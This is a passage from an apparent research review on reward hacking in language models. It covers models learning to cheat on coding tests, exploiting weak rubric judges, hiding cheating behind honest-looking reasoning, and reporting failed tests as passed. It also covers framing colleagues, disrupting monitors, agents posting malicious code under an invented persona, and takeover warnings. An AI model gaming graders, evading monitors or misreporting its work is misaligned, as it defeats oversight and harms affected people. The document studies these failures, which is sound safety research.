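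The KL penalty does little to stop reward hacking. Going from cheating in one of every 1,000 replies to cheating in all of them takes a divergence of only about 6.9 nats. With InstructGPT's beta of 0.02, the penalty would be about 0.14 points, far less than a typical reward for passing the tests.

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, used small grid games to study the gap between an exact reward and the full goal. The model sees the reward but not a second score that includes safety. In one game, a shortcut runs through a hazardous area. GPT-5-mini averaged 28.1 on the visible reward and 13.4 on the hidden score, out of about 40 on each. The researchers then trained smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on the visible reward. That reward rose, but the hidden score didn't improve and sometimes fell. The researchers' explanation is that the models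 were competent enough early on to settle on a high-reward strategy before they had tried a safe one. Encouraging more varied behaviour didn't help.

Some of the gap arose because the prompts did not explain the goal. In a boat-racing game, telling one model to complete laps raised its hidden score from −9 to 22, out of about 45. Another model scored 48 without that instruction.

### Learning to cheat on programming problems

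Golechha and colleagues trained four models, two from the Olmo 3 family (7 and 32 billion parameters) and two from OpenAI's GPT-OSS family (20 and 120 billion). The models wrote programs for competition problems in an isolated environment where the researchers had left three shortcuts available. A model earned 4 points for passing the tests, even if it used a shortcut, and 1 point for laying out its reasoning in the right format.

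The original models never used the shortcuts without some description of them, so the researchers provided one in two ways. In some runs, the instructions described the shortcuts in detail and told the model not to use them. In other runs, the researchers first trained the model on about 70,000 invented news articles, research papers and blog posts about the shortcuts, followed by ordinary SFT, and then left the shortcuts out of the instructions during reinforcement learning.

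When the instructions described the shortcuts but forbade cheating, all four models still learned to cheat under most strengths of the KL penalty. With the invented documents, both Olmo models learned to cheat and neither GPT-OSS model did.

The researchers then gave the models six tests of other misbehaviour. One tests whether a model will frame a colleague, and another whether it will disrupt a monitoring system. The table shows how often the document-trained models misbehaved, in two runs for each size:

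| Model | Average of six tests | Framing a colleague | Disrupting a monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, run 1 | 12.8% | 65% | 4% |
| Olmo 7B, run 2 | 10.0% | 39% | 10% |
| Olmo 32B, run 1 | 6.3% | 25% | 9% |
| Olmo 32B, run 2 | 5.7% | 15% | 15% |

Most of the misbehaviour was in a single test, so the average is a poor measure of how broadly a model had changed. The researchers trained control models in the same way but with the shortcuts disabled, to find out how much of the misbehaviour was due to cheating. The 32-billion-parameter models that cheated clearly misbehaved more than their control. The evidence for the smaller model is weaker, because its control had also become more prone to misbehaviour.

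The largest model, GPT-OSS 120B, didn't follow the pattern and misbehaved hardly more than its control after learning to cheat from the instructions. In a set of runs that mistakenly combined the documents with the instructions, its average misbehaviour fell, while the other three models' rose. Golechha and colleagues conclude that they can produce cheating consistently, but not its spread to other behaviour.

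In two of the four models, training on the invented documents raised the average before any reinforcement learning, which MacDiarmid and colleagues had not seen at Anthropic. Training on documents about cheating may therefore account for some of the misbehaviour that seems to come from cheating itself. The researchers also mixed in no ordinary text at that stage, so the documents were unusually concentrated. However, their grader counted only clear malice, deception or deliberate harm, so it may have missed milder changes.

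### Remedies for the spread

Closing the shortcuts is the most direct remedy, and the comparison with the control models gives it some support, but developers first have to know what the shortcuts are.

In inoculation prompting, the training instructions say that cheating is acceptable. A model that cheats is then following instructions, so training should not reinforce rule-breaking in general. Golechha and colleagues tried six versions of the instructions on the 7-billion-parameter Olmo model, including one that asked it to cheat and one that called cheating misaligned. The model learned to cheat under all six. It framed colleagues and disrupted monitors most often with inoculation prompts, the opposite of the intended effect, though MacDiarmid and colleagues had reported clearer results. Golechha and colleagues later agreed with a reader that misbehaviour was too rare and the error bars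 too wide to say much about inoculation prompting.

In a few comparisons, models trained with a stronger KL penalty (a beta of 0.02) more often wrote reasoning about an honest solution and then cheated anyway. Such reasoning would hide the cheating from anyone monitoring it. One possible reason is that the reference model rarely writes about cheating, so the penalty discourages the policy from writing about it. The researchers stress that they haven't repeated the comparison enough to be sure.

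### When the grader is a language model

No test suite can grade medical advice. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, divide the sources of reward into learned reward models, rules, and language models that act as judges. A judge often works from a rubric, a list of criteria written for each question. It marks each criterion as met or not met, and the reward is

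(total weight of the criteria met) / (total weight of all criteria)

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) distinguish two ways rubric-based rewards can fail. The judge can credit a criterion that the answer doesn't meet, or the rubric can leave out something important. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions, using either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of three leading models from different companies checked the results.

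The judge's errors were measured by taking the criteria it marked as newly satisfied by each version of the policy and calculating the share that the whole panel rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% and did not grow. Both judges made the same kinds of errors. They accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, assumed something the answer had not stated, or accepted text that was only roughly on topic.

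Using a stronger judge did not fix the problems with the rubrics. After medical training with the strong judge, the panel preferred the trained model's answers on 86% of questions when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78% when it did not. On a scale from 1 to 7, completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

This may be because about 90% of the rubrics' weight was on things an answer should contain, and less than 9% on things it should avoid. Rubric writers can easily list the facts and warnings that belong in a good answer, but they can't list every false or irrelevant statement that might spoil one. A policy can therefore raise its score by adding material, as it can with a reward model that favours length. The researchers present this as a correlation and did not test it by changing the weights.

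They also found a warning sign that doesn't require a second judge. They had the policy answer with the rubric in view, then measured how much less probable the same answers were when the policy couldn't see the rubric. This difference shrinks as the policy learns to follow the rubric without being shown it. With the weak judge, the difference stopped shrinking at about the point where the panel's scores peaked, although the training reward was still rising.

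### Planted weaknesses

In ordinary training, nobody knows exactly when reward hacking begins. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted known weaknesses in the judge so that they could tell when it began. The reward was an ordinary judge's score plus a bonus of 0.5 whenever the answer contained an irrelevant feature, such as particular words, a blessing or self-praise. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on two tasks, following instructions and answering health questions.

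The policy exploited the weakness in six of the eight combinations of task and feature. How soon it did so depended on whether the feature already tended to appear in good answers. An odds ratio above 1 means that it was more common in good answers than in bad ones early in training:

| Task | Feature that earned the bonus | Odds ratio | Step at which hacking began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
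| Instructions | A particular format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| Health | Blessings | 1.02 | 68 |
| Health | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Health | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |

Features that accompany good work get some reward along with it, so they become more common even before the bonus has much effect. Although the bonus took effect late, it still substantially reduced performance on the health task. The untrained model scored 42.8, the model given ordinary training scored 47.4, and the model trained with the bonus for self-praise scored 36.1.

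Wang and colleagues also built an AI agent that searches training logs for the start of hacking. The agent sees the answers and their total scores but not the bonus. The best version found all six cases, with an average error of 20 steps, mostly because it was 82 steps late on one of them. Simpler monitors that examined each step separately missed three of the six. Each run had only one planted weakness, while real judges have many at once.

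Detecting hacking is easier than showing that a remedy works, because anything that slows training also delays the hacking. *Rubric Dropout* (2026), which proposes a remedy for rubric-based training, therefore also tracks the full training reward to check that the policy is still learning.

### Predicting which weakness a policy will find

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tried to predict hacking before training starts. Their judges compared answers to mathematics problems with a reference answer, and some would accept empty replies, such as a single punctuation mark or a bare assertion that the answer is correct. A policy can learn such a trick only if it sometimes writes it and the judge sometimes accepts it. The researchers multiply the two rates and call the result exposure:

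exposure = replies per step × how often the policy writes the trick × how often the judge accepts it

Suppose the policy writes one trick in 4% of its replies and the judge accepts it 30% of the time. The policy writes a second trick in only 0.5% of its replies, but the judge accepts it 90% of the time. With 256 replies per step, the first trick earns about 3.1 rewards per step and the second about 1.2, so the policy should exploit the first one sooner, even though the judge is much more likely to accept the second when it appears.

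The policy exploited a trick in 12 of 36 training runs with seven judges. That trick had the highest exposure in all 12 runs, but it was the one the judge accepted most often in only six. A judge's overall accuracy was a poor predictor of whether policies would exploit it. One judge was right on 97.9% of ordinary answers and another on 93.3%, yet on hard problems policies exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs and the less accurate judge in only one.

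All of the exploitation happened on hard problems. GRPO compares each answer with the others in its group, so a trick that the grader accepts gets more weight when most of the other answers fail. The policy gradient gave such tricks about 2.6 times as much weight on hard problems as on easy ones. This may be relevant to the AISI experiment, where the researchers had removed the easy programming problems to make training more efficient.

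In two runs, Lyu and colleagues blocked the trick that the policy had exploited. This only delayed reward hacking by 10 or 20 steps, and the policy then exploited another trick. Exposure also doesn't predict what happens after the policy learns its first trick, since a trick that the judge accepts more readily can later replace the first.

But the policy probably would not have found any of these tricks in the time allowed without planted examples. Only 19 of 174,760 replies from the original model contained one, and the three comparison runs without planted tricks showed no exploitation in 300 steps. For the main runs, the researchers planted tricks in about a quarter of the SFT examples. In six later runs, they planted only two tricks, in 3% to 3.8% of the examples, and exposure again predicted which trick appeared first. All the runs used one small, 1.5-billion-parameter policy and known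 tricks.

### Loopholes in laws and contracts

Rules made for people also reward measurable outcomes without stating their full purpose. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) built 72 simulated settings from such rules. For 32 of the settings, they took real regulations and removed amendments that had closed known loopholes. A 30-billion-parameter model read the rules and wrote plans without being told to look for loopholes, and a second language model simulated and scored the results.

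After training, the model had rediscovered 61% of the loopholes that the amendments had closed. In a setting about air fares, one plan used loopholes closed by nine of the ten amendments. Raising the penalties in the rules to 20 times their usual size delayed the discovery of the first loophole but had little effect on the total number found. When the researchers asked the model to judge its own plans, it flagged only 37% of the loopholes as exploitative.

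Much of this ability was there before training. Sampling the same number of plans from the untrained model recovered 54% of the loopholes. In the fictional settings, sampling recovered 61%, compared with 52% for reinforcement learning. The training procedure also encouraged the policy to search for new loopholes, because the researchers banned the ones it had found after each round and gave extra reward for beating the best score so far. A company that trains a model on business results might not create such strong pressure to find new loopholes.

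A policy trained only on the real regulations found more loopholes in the invented ones than policies trained directly on the invented ones, by more than 15 percentage points in the best case. This suggests that a model can learn a general skill at finding loopholes. The experiment doesn't show that cheating on code spreads to laws, because the policy was trained on regulations, not code. It also didn't test whether the policy would use the loopholes outside the simulation.

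### How serious the problem is

In November 2026, Paul Christiano, who helped invent RLHF at OpenAI and now heads the Alignment Research Center, warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). Field connects this warning to training that rewards models for high scores rather than for actually helping people, and to signs that models are learning to game the grading.

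Christiano's example was a Claude agent in an AISI evaluation. It posted malicious code on the software site GitHub to complete its task, then invented another user to persuade the people in charge that the code was reasonable. METR, an independent evaluator, found in August 2026 that the agents that broke into the company Hugging Face during an OpenAI evaluation seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluation was scored. Both cases show that gaming a test can harm outsiders, but they don't show how much of the behaviour came from rewards for cheating during training.

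In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano put the risk of a takeover within a year closer to 10% than to 1%, and the chance of superintelligence within a year at perhaps one in three if development does not slow. His takeover estimate therefore depends heavily on how fast AI improves, and much less on how often today's models cheat. According to Patel's summary, Christiano thinks that fixing reward hacks and building better graders will help for the next few generations of models, but that no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control.

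Other results give more reason to think the problem is manageable for now. In *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) looked for an internal signal that comes before cheating. They recorded a model's internal activity while it wrote stories about everyday tasks going badly or well, and used the difference in activity between the two kinds of story as the signal. None of the stories involved cheating. On programming tasks with contradictory tests, the signal rose in Qwen3.6-27B over the ten turns before the model cheated. Subtracting a moderate amount of the signal from the model's activity cut cheating from 97% to 39% on one task, and the model spent longer on honest attempts.

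Twice that amount eliminated cheating, but for the wrong reason: in 13 of 20 attempts, the model repeatedly reported that failed tests had passed. The signal was also less useful in other models. In GPT-OSS-20B, it was as high when the model failed honestly as when it cheated, so a monitor based on it would raise many false alarms.

In an assessment of cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic says that what it calls biased reasoning has become less common in its released models over time, and suggests that better training environments are responsible. But its tests before release had not shown how severe the misbehaviour was, and it warns that reducing reward hacking can become harder. Tests are less informative if models recognise them. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) quotes Christiano saying that models already do this, and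 that they adjust to what they think an evaluator is looking for. Golechha and colleagues saw a hint of this in one of their cheating models, which misbehaved less when the prompt mentioned an evaluation than when the prompt asked for good behaviour.

The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether graders can keep up with the models they grade. In the experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues, the strong judge had 120 billion parameters and the main policy had 7 billion. Wang and colleagues used judges with 27 billion parameters to grade a policy with 4 billion. These results support the view that a stronger grader can limit a weaker model's cheating, but Christiano is concerned about models that are more capable than any available grader.
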